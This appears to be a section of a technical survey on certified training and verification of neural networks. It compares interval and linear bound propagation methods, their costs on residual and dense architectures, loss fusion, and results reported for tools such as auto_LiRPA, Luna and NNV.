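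The quadratic number of connections in a dense block increases the work of backward bounds and of a plain pass in the same proportion. Suppose the block has m layers, its input has k channels, and every layer adds g more. Layer i then reads k + (i − 1)g channels, and together the layers read mk + gm(m − 1)/2. A plain pass and a backward row both do work in proportion to this total, so their ratio does not depend on m.

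Dense connections add relaxations. In the usual DenseNet design, each layer applies its own batch normalisation and ReLU to all its inputs, so the output of an early layer goes through a different ReLU for each later layer. Each of these ReLUs has its own bounding lines and its own error. The number of inner-layer bounds need not grow in the same way, because batch normalisation only scales and shifts each neuron. One interval for the early output therefore gives the exact interval at each of these ReLUs.

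The backward pass needs more memory than in a feedforward network, where it stores only the current layer's matrix. In a residual block, it must also store the matrix for the block's input while it goes through the convolutional branch. In a dense block, it stores one matrix for the input and one for each layer it has not yet processed, which is m + 1 matrices when it enters an m-layer block from the output. It does not need a matrix for every connection because it adds each contribution to the matrix already stored for the earlier layer, though the newest contributions take up temporary space until they are added.

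For example, a dense block with 12 layers that each add 32 channels to a 64-channel input on a 32 × 32 grid outputs 448 channels, or 458,752 values. For nine margins, the waiting matrices hold about 4.1 million coefficients, which take only 17 MB per image for the lower bounds alone. Bounding the last layer's 32,768 neurons takes far more memory, because each neuron's row covers all 416 channels that the layer reads. Stored in full, the matrix has 14 billion entries and takes 56 GB, thirteen times as much as a matrix between two ordinary layers of 32 channels.

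Training also has to store the merged matrices, but the additions require no extra storage because the derivative of a sum does not depend on the values being added.

### Cancellation between branches

Merging coefficients also makes linear bounds tighter where branches pull in opposite directions. The simplest example is

y = x − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1],

which is a residual block whose inner function is −ReLU(x). For positive x the two terms cancel and y is zero. For negative x the ReLU is zero and y = x. The true range is therefore [−1, 0].

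IBP gives x the range [−1, 1] and −ReLU(x) the range [−1, 0], and adds them to get [−2, 1]. Reaching −2 would require x to be −1 in one branch and 1 in the other.

For linear bounds, the lines are αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Putting the upper line into y gives

y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2 ≥ −1,

and the lower line gives y ≤ (1 − α)x ≤ 1 − α. The result depends on the slope:

| Method | Range of y |
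|---|---|
| True range | [−1, 0] |
| IBP | [−2, 1] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [−1, 1] |
| Linear bounds, equal slopes (α = 1/2) | [−1, 1/2] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [−1, 0] |

The lower end is exact in all three linear versions. The upper end is exact only when α = 1, because the lower line then has the same slope as the skip connection and cancels it. The area rule cannot identify this slope, since the area between the lines is 1 for every α.

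A slope of 1 is not a good default for residual networks either. With the sign changed, the example becomes y = x + ReLU(x), whose true range is [−1, 2]. Both terms now increase with x, so they take their extremes at the same inputs and IBP is exact. Linear bounds with α = 0 are also exact, but α = 1 gives y ≥ 2x and therefore a lower bound of −2. The best slope depends on the coefficients with which the branches are added, which is one reason to optimise it for each neuron.

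IBP's looseness can build up over many blocks. Applying x − ReLU(x) again changes nothing because y is never positive, so the true range stays at [−1, 0] however often the block repeats. IBP's lower bound drops by 1 with each block, giving [−11, 1] after ten. Full backward bounds with α = 1 stay at [−1, 0] because the upper bound of 0 after the first block fixes all later ReLUs at zero.

The hybrid IBP+backward method recovers only part of this. Suppose another ReLU follows the first block, making the output ReLU(y), which is always zero. IBP gives the interval [−2, 1] for y, so the method treats the second ReLU as unstable and uses the upper line (y + 2)/3. The backward pass through the block with α = 1 then finds y ≤ 0, so the final upper bound is 2/3. Pure IBP gives 1, while full backward bounds give the correct value of zero. The merged coefficients cancel in the hybrid's final pass,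 but the line at the second ReLU is still loose because it is computed from the IBP interval.

### Batch normalisation, concatenation and pooling

**Batch normalisation** subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. In a finished network these values are fixed, so the operation is affine and adds no looseness to the bounds. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, so changing one image affects the others. Wong and colleagues note that their bounds don't formally cover this case. They approximate it by treating the scale and shift as ordinary parameters, as at test time.

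**Concatenation** only places vectors side by side. The backward rule splits the columns of the coefficient matrix into one group per vector and adds each group to the coefficient matrix at the node that produced that vector. This step is exact and requires no multiplications.

**Average pooling** is affine, so its backward rule is also exact. **Max pooling** needs a relaxation. In a simple one, the lower bound is any single input, since the maximum is at least as large as each input. The upper bound is a constant, the largest of the inputs' upper bounds. If one input is always at least as large as the others, the maximum equals that input and the relaxation can be exact. The dual layers of Wong and colleagues are modular, so they can handle a max pooling layer and a following ReLU separately. Earlier dual methods had to analyse the two as a single activation.

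### What the libraries support

auto_LiRPA, the library that grew out of the paper by Xu and colleagues, handles general computational graphs defined in PyTorch. A user writes only the ordinary forward computation, and the library derives the bounds. According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, the same function computes IBP, full backward, forward and hybrid bounds. The backward rule of each operator returns one pair of coefficient matrices for each of its inputs, which is what the graph algorithm needs at a node where branches meet.

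The models in auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, as of July 2026, include a DenseNet, an 18-layer ResNet and a ResNeXt (a residual network with several parallel branches per block) for CIFAR-10. They also include wide residual networks for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with smaller images, as well as recurrent networks and Transformers. The project added support for DenseNet, ResNeXt and wide residual networks in June 2020, according to its README, which Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* reproduces. Max pooling with optimised slopes followed in July 2021.

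auto_LiRPA supports general graphs, but not every operation. To add an operator that the library lacks, users write a class with the operator's bounding rules and register it, as described in *Custom Operators*. Connecting existing operations in a new way does not require this.

Luna covers fewer operations. LeCates and Wu's 2026 list includes convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, addition and subtraction, which are enough for many residual networks. It omits concatenation and pooling, so Luna cannot currently handle a standard DenseNet. Luna supports 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 verification competition VNN-COMP, including residual networks for CIFAR-100 with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

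LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on those CIFAR-100 networks, optimising the slopes for 20 steps with a limit of 300 seconds per case. On CPUs, Luna finished 170 of the 200 cases and auto_LiRPA finished 100. On an A100 GPU, both finished all 200, in an average of 13 seconds for Luna and 25 seconds for auto_LiRPA, and their bounds were equally wide. Both tools use the same kind of backward traversal, so the difference in speed comes from their implementations, not from a more efficient way to handle skip connections.

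NNV, a MATLAB verification tool, instead passes sets called stars forward through the network. Each star describes a layer's possible values by linear constraints on shared variables. NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers*, as of May 2026, lists addition layers for skip connections, two kinds of concatenation, and both average and max pooling. NNV merges batch normalisation into the preceding convolutional or fully connected layer. The operations needed for residual and dense networks are therefore also available outside the LiRPA family, but the estimates of computation for backward linear passes don't apply to star sets.

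## Cheaper bounds for the inner layers

Skip connections do not change the asymptotic complexity, but full backward bounds still need one backward pass for every hidden neuron. These passes only find the interval [l, u] over which the method draws each neuron's two lines. Researchers have found three main ways to get these intervals with less computation: estimating them with random vectors, taking them from IBP, and stopping each backward pass early. Random estimates can be wrong, while IBP and shortened passes always give valid but usually wider intervals.

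### Estimating bounds with random vectors

Wong and colleagues used equal slopes, so the two lines at each ReLU are parallel. Every neuron in a layer then has a linear function of the input built from the same ReLU slopes, and the coefficients of these functions form the rows of one matrix A. Bounding a neuron requires the value of its function at the centre of the box and ε‖a‖₁, where a is the neuron's row of A and the ℓ1 norm ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

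The values at the centre take little computation, because passing x₀ forward through the weight matrices and slopes gives Ax₀ for the whole layer without forming A. The norms are harder to compute because the absolute value is not a linear function. Computing them exactly requires every entry of A, and therefore the large matrix products that make full bounds computationally intensive.

Sampling from a Cauchy distribution avoids those products. This distribution looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. If c₁, …, cₙ are independent standard Cauchy numbers, the sum a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ has the same distribution as ‖a‖₁ times a single standard Cauchy number. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number has median 1, so that of the sum has median ‖a‖₁. For example, for the row (3, −4), the median of |3c₁ − 4c₂| over many draws approaches 7. Each random vector c gives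 one draw for every neuron in a layer, because pushing it forward gives Ac, which contains one such sum per neuron.

The offsets of the upper lines need a similar step. At an unstable neuron the upper line has the offset t = u|l|/(u − l), which enters a lower bound only if the neuron's coefficient ν is negative. The total is

Σ t·max(0, −ν) = ½(Σ|tν| − Σ tν).

The sum Σ|tν| is again an ℓ1 norm, so random vectors scaled by t can estimate it. The sum Σ tν is linear and takes one ordinary vector. The whole algorithm runs forward:

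1. Draw r Cauchy vectors at the input and push them through the first weight matrix.
2. At each layer, take the medians, compute l and u for all neurons, and choose the slopes.
3. Draw r new vectors for this ReLU layer, scale them by the offsets, and add the one vector for the linear sum.
4. Multiply the older vectors by the slopes, push old and new vectors through the next weight matrix, and return to step 2.

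In the example with six layers of 1,000 neurons, exact equal-slope bounds for the hidden layers take 10 billion operations. With r = 50, the random vectors take about 765 million, the equivalent of 130 plain passes. Wong and colleagues say that the number of operations grows linearly with the number of hidden units when using random vectors, and quadratically with the exact method. This holds at a fixed depth. Every ReLU layer adds its own set of vectors, and each set has to pass through all later layers, so the number of operations still grows with the square of the depth.

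The method relies on equal slopes. CROWN chooses its slopes separately for each neuron it bounds, so there is no single sequence of matrices to multiply a random vector by.

### Why estimates can be used for training but not for certificates

For large r, the median has a relative standard error of about π/(2√r), or roughly 50% with 10 vectors, 22% with 50 and 16% with 100. About half of the estimates fall below the true norm. An interval based on an underestimate can exclude values that the neuron takes, and lines drawn over that interval may then fail to enclose the ReLU. Later layers use those lines, so a single underestimate can invalidate the final bound, and a network with thousands of hidden neurons will almost certainly have some underestimates.

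Training can tolerate these errors because it only needs a loss whose gradient usually points in a useful direction. Gradient descent already works despite the noise from random batches of images. After training, a program can compute the exact bounds once per test image, which takes less memory than during training because it doesn't store anything for gradients.

If even one exact computation is too large, the random vectors can give a certificate that holds with high probability. Wong and colleagues replace the median with a geometric mean, which has a proven limit on how often it falls too low. They then enlarge each estimate by a safety factor and take the largest of several independent estimates. For a small MNIST network, one certificate relies on 6,572 estimates. To make all of them valid with 99% probability, the paper's example uses ten estimates of each quantity, each from 200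 random vectors, and divides them by 0.78. Each norm then needs 2,000 vectors, but an MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so computing the input norms exactly would take less computation in a network this small.

### Results with random projections

MNIST was the only dataset on which Wong and colleagues could easily train without projections, so they used it to measure the effect of r. Ten random vectors were enough for a test error comparable to that of exact training. An epoch took less than a minute on one GPU and used under 700 MB of memory, while the exact method had needed gigabytes of memory and hours of training. With the 50 vectors used in most of the experiments, the small network reached a certified error of 4.99% at ε = 0.1, compared with 4.48% for exact training. The projections also narrowed the gap between training and test error, which Wong and colleagues attribute to the added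 noise.

The advantage of random projections over the exact method grows with layer size. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of GPU memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units. Random projections handled 4.2 million units in 0.96 seconds, and their running time grew in proportion to the number of units.

These savings made it possible to train the residual network with 107,496 hidden units. One epoch took 1,685 seconds, so all 60 took about 28 hours. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the network had a certified error of 46.1%, compared with 80% for the best earlier result. The paper's headline figure of 36.4% comes from a cascade, a sequence of networks in which each one trains only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, the cascade returns the first certified prediction. The cascade raised the error on clean images from 31.7% to 35.9%.

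These results were a large advance in 2018, but training was still much slower than with IBP. Zhang and colleagues measured training times for one of the larger CIFAR-10 networks at 1,407 seconds with IBP and 51,145 seconds with the projected bounds.

### IBP for the hidden layers and one backward pass

IBP+backward uses IBP to compute the intervals of all hidden neurons, so it needs only one backward pass, from the margins to the pixels.

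In a network with L layers of n neurons, the row for one margin starts with the n coefficients of the last weight matrix. It has to cross the other L − 1 layers, at n² operations each. With n_L outputs, the backward pass therefore takes

(L − 1)n_L n²

operations, and IBP adds about 2Ln². The total is less than n_L + 2 plain passes, whatever the width or depth. Zhang and colleagues point out that training needs only lower bounds on the margins, so the pass can also leave out the matrices for the upper bounds.

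For ten outputs, the running example gives:

| Computation | Operations | Relative to a plain pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pass | 6 million | 1 |
| Full backward bounds, exact count | 20 billion | 3,300 |
| Hidden layers with 50 random vectors | 765 million | 130 |
| IBP+backward | 62 million | 10 |

Loss fusion can remove the remaining factor of about ten, which comes from the number of classes. Skip connections don't change the overhead relative to a plain pass, because the backward pass merges coefficients as usual.

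CROWN-IBP, the feedforward version by Zhang and colleagues, combines the result with plain IBP bounds during training. For each margin it uses

(1 − β) × (IBP bound) + β × (IBP+backward bound).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. In most of the experiments, β, the weight on the linear bound, falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises from 0 to its target, so training uses the linear bounds mainly at the start, when IBP is very loose. As the network adapts to IBP, the average difference between the two bounds shrinks almost to zero. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where linear bounds had worked better than IBP in earlier studies, β stays at 1.

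In experiments, training with CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP. There are nine margins, and Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why the ratio is lower than that. Most runs compute the linear bounds only while ε is rising, and the extra arithmetic makes better use of the GPU. The network that took 51,145 seconds to train with random projections took 4,137 seconds with CROWN-IBP. The largest CIFAR-10 network took about 25 hours on four GPUs, compared with 11 hours for IBP.

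At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified error of the largest network was 66.94% with CROWN-IBP and 70.81% with IBP. This gain alone does not show that tighter bounds are better for training, because CROWN-IBP training ends with IBP bounds in this experiment.

### When IBP intervals are good enough

The two-layer example from the first section already used IBP intervals for its hidden neurons, and its output bounds were about [−42, 24.3]. Full backward bounds with α = 0 give the same result.

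The first hidden layer's bounds cannot improve, because IBP is exact for an affine function of a box. In the second layer, q₁ = 4a₁ − 2a₂. For the upper bound, a₂ has a negative coefficient, so it is replaced by its lower line, which is zero. The upper line of 4a₁ then reaches the IBP maximum of 28. For the lower bound, a₁ is replaced by its lower line, also zero, and −2a₂ reaches the IBP minimum of −36. Neither bound improves on IBP, because each keeps only one neuron and so has no terms that can cancel.

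A tighter interval helps the final pass only if it changes a ReLU's line. The interval for q₂ = 2a₁ + a₂ narrows from [0, 32] to about [0, 24.3], but the ReLU is the identity on both intervals, so its line stays the same.

That happened in the residual example with two ReLUs, and it can also happen without skip connections. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let the first hidden layer compute

a₁ = ReLU(1 + x) and a₂ = ReLU(1 − x).

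Neither ReLU ever receives a negative input, so a₁ + a₂ is always 2. The second layer computes q = a₁ + a₂ − 1, which is always 1, and b = ReLU(q). The network's margin is 1.25 − b, so its true value is always 0.25.

IBP lets a₁ and a₂ range over [0, 2] independently and gives q the interval [−1, 3]. IBP+backward therefore treats the last ReLU as unstable and uses the upper line b ≤ ¾(q + 1). Its backward pass then finds that q is exactly 1, but the line has already been drawn, and at q = 1 it gives 1.5. The three methods give these lower bounds on the margin:

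| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| IBP | −1.75 |
| IBP+backward | −0.25 |
| Full backward bounds | 0.25 |

Only full backward bounds certify the input. The choice of α makes no difference here, because the margin depends on the upper line.

### The guarantee from a lower slope of 0

In the two-layer example, IBP+backward was looser than IBP when it used the area rule (CROWN's adaptive choice between slopes 0 and 1), but not when it used slope 0. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that IBP+backward with slope 0 is never looser than IBP, for any network. They wrote IBP as a backward pass too, with horizontal lines at ReLU(l) and ReLU(u) as the bounds for each neuron. With slope 0, the lines of IBP+backward stay between these two over the interval [l, u].

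The final bound is at least as tight as IBP because no step of the backward pass loosens it. Suppose the pass stopped at some layer and minimised its current linear function over that layer's IBP intervals. Stopping at the output would give the IBP bound. To go back one layer, the pass first crosses a weight matrix, where coefficients can cancel but cannot lower the minimum. It then replaces each activation with a line that stays inside the activation's IBP interval, which cannot lower the minimum either. The last step uses the exact box of pixels instead of the intervals of the first hidden layer.

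Lyu and colleagues tested both rules on a large convolutional network that they had trained with IBP on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, the results were:

| Bounds | Certified error | Mean lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 2.125 |
| IBP+backward, adaptive slope | 85.66% | −12.016 |
| IBP+backward, slope 0 | 70.01% | 2.152 |

Slope 0 removes the large loss, but the gain over IBP is tiny. Lyu and colleagues attribute the small gain to "dead" neurons, whose inputs are never positive in the box. Most neurons in the IBP-trained network were dead, and for dead neurons the linear bounds are identical to IBP's. In an ordinarily trained network, over 95% of the neurons were unstable, and the linear bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP's.

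On an MNIST network with ordinary training, the adaptive rule usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0, although nothing guarantees this. A program that certifies a finished network can run both rules and keep the higher lower bound for each margin, since both bounds are valid. This doubles the computation in the backward pass.

### Shortened backward passes

A full backward pass for a hidden neuron produces two linear functions of the input, one below the neuron's value and one above it. CROWN uses these functions only to compute an interval for the neuron. Relaxed-CROWN-v, the method of Lyu and colleagues, keeps them so that later passes can stop early.

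To bound layer k, the method starts an ordinary backward pass but stops after v layers, which leaves a linear function of the neurons in layer k − v. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with the neuron's stored lower function, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its stored upper function. The result is a lower bound that is linear in the input. For an upper bound, the method swaps the two functions. If fewer than v layers remain, the pass continues to the input.

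In the six-layer example, the cost for the hidden layers depends on v as follows, leaving out multiplications by zero:

| Layers per backward pass | Operations for the hidden layers |
|---|---|
| v = 1 | 8 billion |
| v = 2 | 14 billion |
| v = 3 | 18 billion |
| v = 4 (full backward bounds) | 20 billion |

A shortened pass reduces computation only modestly in such a shallow network. The reduction is larger with many layers because computation grows as vLn³ instead of L²n³. It is still cubic in the width, so a shortened pass cannot replace IBP in wide networks.

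With v = 1, the method needs no real backward pass at all and can run forward like IBP. Lyu and colleagues call this case Linear Bound Propagation (LBP) and note its similarity to forward mode. Their first theorem gives the rule for one layer. Suppose each neuron z_j in the previous layer satisfies

L_j(x) ≤ z_j ≤ U_j(x),

where L_j and U_j are linear functions of the input. Minimising L_j and maximising U_j over the box gives the interval for z_j, and hence a lower line s_j z_j + t_j and an upper line s′_j z_j + t′_j for its ReLU. If the slopes are not negative, a neuron z = Σ w_j ReLU(z_j) + b in the next layer satisfies

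z ≥ b + Σ w_j(s_j L_j(x) + t_j) + Σ w_j(s′_j U_j(x) + t′_j).

The first sum covers the positive weights and the second the negative weights. Swapping the lower and upper lines and functions gives the upper bound. The proof only substitutes one inequality into another. The condition on the slopes ensures that a lower line goes with a lower function, and all the usual ReLU lines satisfy it.

LBP also needs less memory. A full backward pass may need a matrix between any two layers, so its memory grows with the largest product of two layer sizes. LBP stores only matrices between the input and one layer at a time. For a convolutional layer of 65,536 neurons and a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, one such matrix takes about 0.8 GB, while a matrix between two layers of 65,536 neurons takes about 17 GB. Lyu and colleagues report that CROWN needed more than 12 GB for one CIFAR-10 image even on a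 small four-layer convolutional network. On the larger network from the slope experiment, CROWN did not fit on the GPU and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

Stopping early can lose cancellations. In the two-layer example, LBP gives the same lower bound of −56 as forward mode. With v = 2, the pass reaches the first hidden layer and recovers the bound of −42. A shortened pass can combine opposing terms within the layers it crosses, but then it must use functions that the method chose without accounting for how later layers would combine them.

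### Forward bounds followed by a backward pass

Forward+Backward uses forward linear bounds to compute the intervals of the hidden neurons, then makes a full backward pass from the output. Lyu and colleagues call the feedforward version CROWN-LBP. In the example with the constant q, the forward functions 1 + x and 1 − x add to 2, so the method finds that q is 1 and certifies the input, as full backward bounds do.

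Lyu and colleagues prove that if all methods use slope 0, CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP, which is at least as tight as both LBP and IBP+backward. Neither LBP nor IBP+backward is always tighter than the other. The proof relies on the fact that a narrower interval never gives a worse line when the slope is 0. This is not always true under the adaptive rule. If a neuron's interval shrinks from [−3, 2] to [−1, 2], the rule changes the lower slope from 0 to 1, and the new line is lower for negative inputs.

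On an MNIST network with ordinary training, Lyu and colleagues measured these average times per image on one GPU:

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| IBP | 0.006 s |
| IBP+backward | 0.011 s |
| LBP | 0.027 s |
| CROWN-LBP | 0.032 s |
| CROWN | 0.25 s |

CROWN-LBP was about eight times faster than CROWN and three times slower than IBP+backward. The extra time can be worthwhile when certifying a finished network. Lyu and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with IBP, using leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. At ε = 2/255, its certified error was 52.02% with IBP bounds and 47.26% with CROWN-LBP. At 8/255, the gap was much smaller, with errors of 69.05% and 68.45%.

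Forward+Backward takes O((D_x + D_y)r) operations and IBP+backward takes O(D_y r), where D_x again counts the inputs that may change and D_y the outputs. On CIFAR-10, Forward+Backward needs about four times as much arithmetic as IBP+backward if ten pixels may change, but more than 300 times as much if every pixel may change. The latter is far too much for routine training.

The computation needed for forward bounds depends on how many input quantities can vary, not on how large the image is. A uniform change in brightness alters every pixel but depends on only one unknown number. If the program treats that number as the input, D_x is 1, and the forward bounds add very little computation to the backward pass. Networks that control a machine from a few sensor readings also have a small D_x. For a network that generates an image from ten numbers, forward bounds alone may be better, because a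 backward pass would need a row for every output pixel.

Where D_x is large, a program can still skip the passes for neurons that IBP shows to be stable, as Luna does. The neuron counts of Lyu and colleagues suggest that this would skip few passes in their network with ordinary training, where fewer than 5% of the neurons were stable. It would skip most of the passes in their IBP-trained network, where most neurons were dead, but tighter intervals would also help little there.

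## Removing the dependence on the number of classes

When IBP supplies the intervals for the hidden neurons, the remaining computation for linear bounds comes from the outputs. The backward pass carries one row per margin, so for K classes IBP+backward has complexity O(Kr). CIFAR-10 needs nine rows, Tiny ImageNet 199 and ImageNet 999. Zhang and colleagues describe CROWN-IBP as well suited to networks whose output layer is much smaller than the hidden layers, a condition that holds with ten classes but often not with a thousand.

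Training uses the margins only to compute the loss, which is a single number per image. Xu and colleagues therefore bound the loss directly, a technique they call loss fusion. The backward pass then carries one row regardless of the number of classes.

### Bounding the loss in one pass

The cross-entropy loss from the first section is log S, where

S = 1 + Σ exp(−m_j).

The 1 comes from the true class, whose margin against itself is always zero. The negated margins t_j = −m_j, which grow as a rival class's score rises relative to the true class's, are easier to work with.

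Without fusion, a program uses a separate row to compute an upper bound on each t_j, then substitutes these bounds into S. With fusion, it adds S to the computational graph as the only output, so the negation, exponentials and sum become ordinary nodes and the backward pass starts at S.

The exponential is the only new operation that needs a relaxation. Its curve bends upward, so the chord between two of its points lies above it. If t lies in [l, u], then

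exp(t) ≤ e^l + s(t − l), with s = (e^u − e^l)/(u − l).

The full computation has five steps:

1. Run IBP through the whole network, including the negated margins, to get an interval [l_j, u_j] for each t_j.
2. Draw the chord of the exponential over each of these intervals.
3. Add the chords. This bounds S by a constant plus s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + …, a single linear function of the negated margins.
4. Multiply this one row of coefficients by the last weight matrix and continue the backward pass to the pixels as usual.
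5. Take the maximum over the box of permitted images, and then its logarithm.

The program can apply the logarithm at the end because the logarithm is increasing, so the largest loss is the logarithm of the largest S. If log S were the output node instead, the program would also have to relax the logarithm, which could loosen the bound.

Step 3 produces a weighted sum of the negated margins. Each weight s_j is the average slope of the exponential over the interval of t_j, so a rival class whose score might come close to the true class's score gets a much larger weight than one whose score stays far below it. Every weight is positive, so the pass never needs a lower line for the exponential. It also needs no coefficient matrix for a lower bound, because training only uses an upper bound on the loss.

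In the example with six layers of 1,000 neurons, the single row takes about 5 million operations to cross the hidden layers, and IBP takes 12 million. The table adds this line to the earlier counts for ten outputs:

| Computation | Operations | Relative to a plain pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pass | 6 million | 1 |
| Full backward bounds, exact count | 20 billion | 3,300 |
| Hidden layers with 50 random vectors | 765 million | 130 |
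| IBP+backward | 62 million | 10 |
| IBP+backward with loss fusion | 17 million | 3 |
| IBP | 12 million | 2 |

With 200 outputs, IBP+backward needs about 1 billion operations, equivalent to 170 plain passes, and with 1,000 outputs it needs about 5 billion. The fused version stays between 17 and 18 million. With two classes there is only one margin, so fusion saves nothing.

Fusion reduces memory by a similar factor. The dense block described earlier, with 12 layers on a 32 × 32 grid, outputs 458,752 values. With 199 margins, the coefficient matrix for that output has 91 million entries and takes 365 MB per image, or 36.5 GB for a batch of 100. With fusion, the matrix is a single row, which takes 1.8 MB per image, or 183 MB for the batch. Training must store many such matrices, so this reduction often determines whether training is possible.

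### When the fused bound is tighter

Fusion can also tighten the bound on the loss. Bounding each margin separately assumes that one perturbation can push every margin to its worst value at once. The fused pass adds the coefficients of all margins before it reaches the pixels, so coefficients with opposite signs can cancel, as they do where branches of a residual network meet.

Take three classes and an input with a single pixel x between −1 and 1, and let the two negated margins be x and −x. Each has an upper bound of 1, so the unfused bound is

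log(1 + e + e) = log 6.44, or about 1.86.

Both upper bounds are exact, but no input reaches both. The chord of the exponential over [−1, 1] is 1.543 + 1.175t. Adding the chords for t = x and t = −x cancels x, which leaves

log(1 + 1.543 + 1.543) = log 4.09, or about 1.41.

This is the true maximum, which the loss reaches at both x = 1 and x = −1.

Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues generalises this comparison. Let S̄ be the upper bound on S from the fused backward pass, and let m̲_j be the lower bound on margin j. If both methods use the same numerical bounds on the margins, then

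largest true loss ≤ log S̄ ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−m̲_j)).

The right-hand side is the unfused bound. (The theorem in an earlier preprint by Xu and colleagues calls S̄ a lower bound on S, which is a slip, since a lower bound on S could not limit the loss from above.)

The first inequality holds because every step of the fused pass can only raise the upper bound. In the proof of the second, the unfused method is viewed as a backward pass with a different line for the exponential. Putting the bound u into exp(t) replaces the curve with a horizontal line at height e^u. That line has zero slope, so no coefficients remain to pass back, and the sum of the heights is the final bound. The chord meets the horizontal line at t = u and lies below it everywhere else in the interval. All other relaxations are the same in the two methods, so by this argument the fused bound is at least as tight.

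This last step requires that the backward pass not end with a value of t larger than u, a condition the theorem does not state. Beyond t = u, the chord rises above the horizontal line. Suppose the only margin is ReLU(z), with z in [−1, 1]. IBP puts the negated margin in [−1, 0], and the horizontal line gives S ≤ 2. If the backward pass uses a lower line of slope 1 for the ReLU, the margin can fall to −1 and the negated margin can rise to 1. The chord over [−1, 0], extended to 1, has a height of 1.63 there, so the fused bound is S ≤ 2.63. This is still valid, but looser than the horizontal line's bound, which was supposed to be the weaker of the two.

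When IBP supplies the intervals and the lower slope is 0, the fused bound is never looser than the loss that IBP alone would give. The argument that Lyu and colleagues used for margins also applies to S. If the pass stopped at the margins and inserted their IBP bounds, the chords would give exactly the IBP value of S, and continuing the pass with slope 0 cannot loosen that value. Xu and colleagues mention slope 0 as an option for training ReLU networks with loss fusion.

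### Why the guarantee can fail in practice

The theorem compares two methods that start from the same bounds on the margins. In a remark after the proof, Xu and colleagues note that their implementation does not meet this premise. The unfused method bounds each margin with a backward pass. The fused method needs intervals for the margins before its only backward pass begins, so it has to take them from IBP. The fused method's chords are therefore usually drawn over wider intervals, which can outweigh the gain from merging the rows.

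Suppose there are two classes, so that S has one negated margin t. IBP puts t in [−1, 1], while the backward pass shows that t is at most 0.5. The unfused method uses the better number and gets

log(1 + e^0.5) = log 2.65, or about 0.97.

The fused method has already drawn its chord over [−1, 1]. The same backward pass tells it that t is at most 0.5, but the height of the chord there is 2.13, compared with 1.65 for the curve. The fused bound is therefore

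log(1 + 2.13) = log 3.13, or about 1.14.

Pure IBP gives log 3.72, or about 1.31, so the fused bound still improves on it. If the chord had ended at 0.5, it would have met the curve there, and the fused and unfused bounds would have been equal.

The gap grows quickly with the width of the interval. If IBP bounds t within [−10, 10] and the backward pass still gives 0.5, the unfused bound remains 0.97. The chord now rises to e^10, about 22,000, and its height at 0.5 is about 11,600. The fused loss is 9.36, and the loss from IBP alone is 10.0. Halving the height lowers the loss by only about 0.7, so the fused loss cannot be far below the IBP loss when t lies near the middle of a wide interval. Training schedules reduce the problem by starting with a very small ε, which keeps the intervals narrow at first.

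A backward pass for each margin would give the chords tighter intervals, but it would bring back the O(Kr) complexity that fusion is meant to avoid. The choice is between one row with looser chords and K − 1 rows without chords. Which bound is tighter depends on how much the margins' coefficients cancel and how loose the IBP intervals are.

Recent experience suggests that the difference can affect the trained network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared several certified training methods after extensive automatic tuning. They ran CROWN-IBP without loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because it generally performed better that way. Looser chords are a plausible reason, although fusion changes the gradients as well as the value of the loss. Unfused training with only nine margins is practical on current hardware, and they used Nvidia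 H100 GPUs. With hundreds of classes, the alternative to fusion is usually pure IBP.

### Time and memory at a fixed batch size

Xu and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to train four networks on four Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPUs, which have 44 GB of memory in total. The networks were large by the standards of certified training in 2020, but much smaller than those in ordinary use. The plain convolutional network has five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, with batch normalisation. The DenseNet has three dense blocks, with two, four and four layers, and each layer adds 32 channels. The wide residual network has three blocks, with a width factor of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Tiny ImageNet. The ResNeXt has three blocks for CIFAR-10 and six for Tiny ImageNet.

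The table gives the time per epoch and the total GPU memory for ordinary training, IBP, and IBP+backward with and without fusion:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | IBP | Unfused | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer CNN | 12 s, 4.4 GB | 22 s, 7.1 GB | 56 s, 20.5 GB | 33 s, 10.3 GB |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 22 s, 6.6 GB | 54 s, 16.8 GB | out of memory | 91 s, 27.5 GB |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 19 s, 7.2 GB | 44 s, 13.5 GB | out of memory | 75 s, 22.0 GB |
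| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 15 s, 4.7 GB | 32 s, 11.3 GB | 133 s, 43.7 GB | 56 s, 18.6 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer CNN | 57 s, 4.2 GB | 112 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 163 s, 10.6 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet | 135 s, 8.6 GB | 319 s, 20.6 GB | out of memory | 514 s, 34.8 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 133 s, 10.9 GB | 408 s, 24.1 GB | out of memory | 636 s, 39.1 GB |
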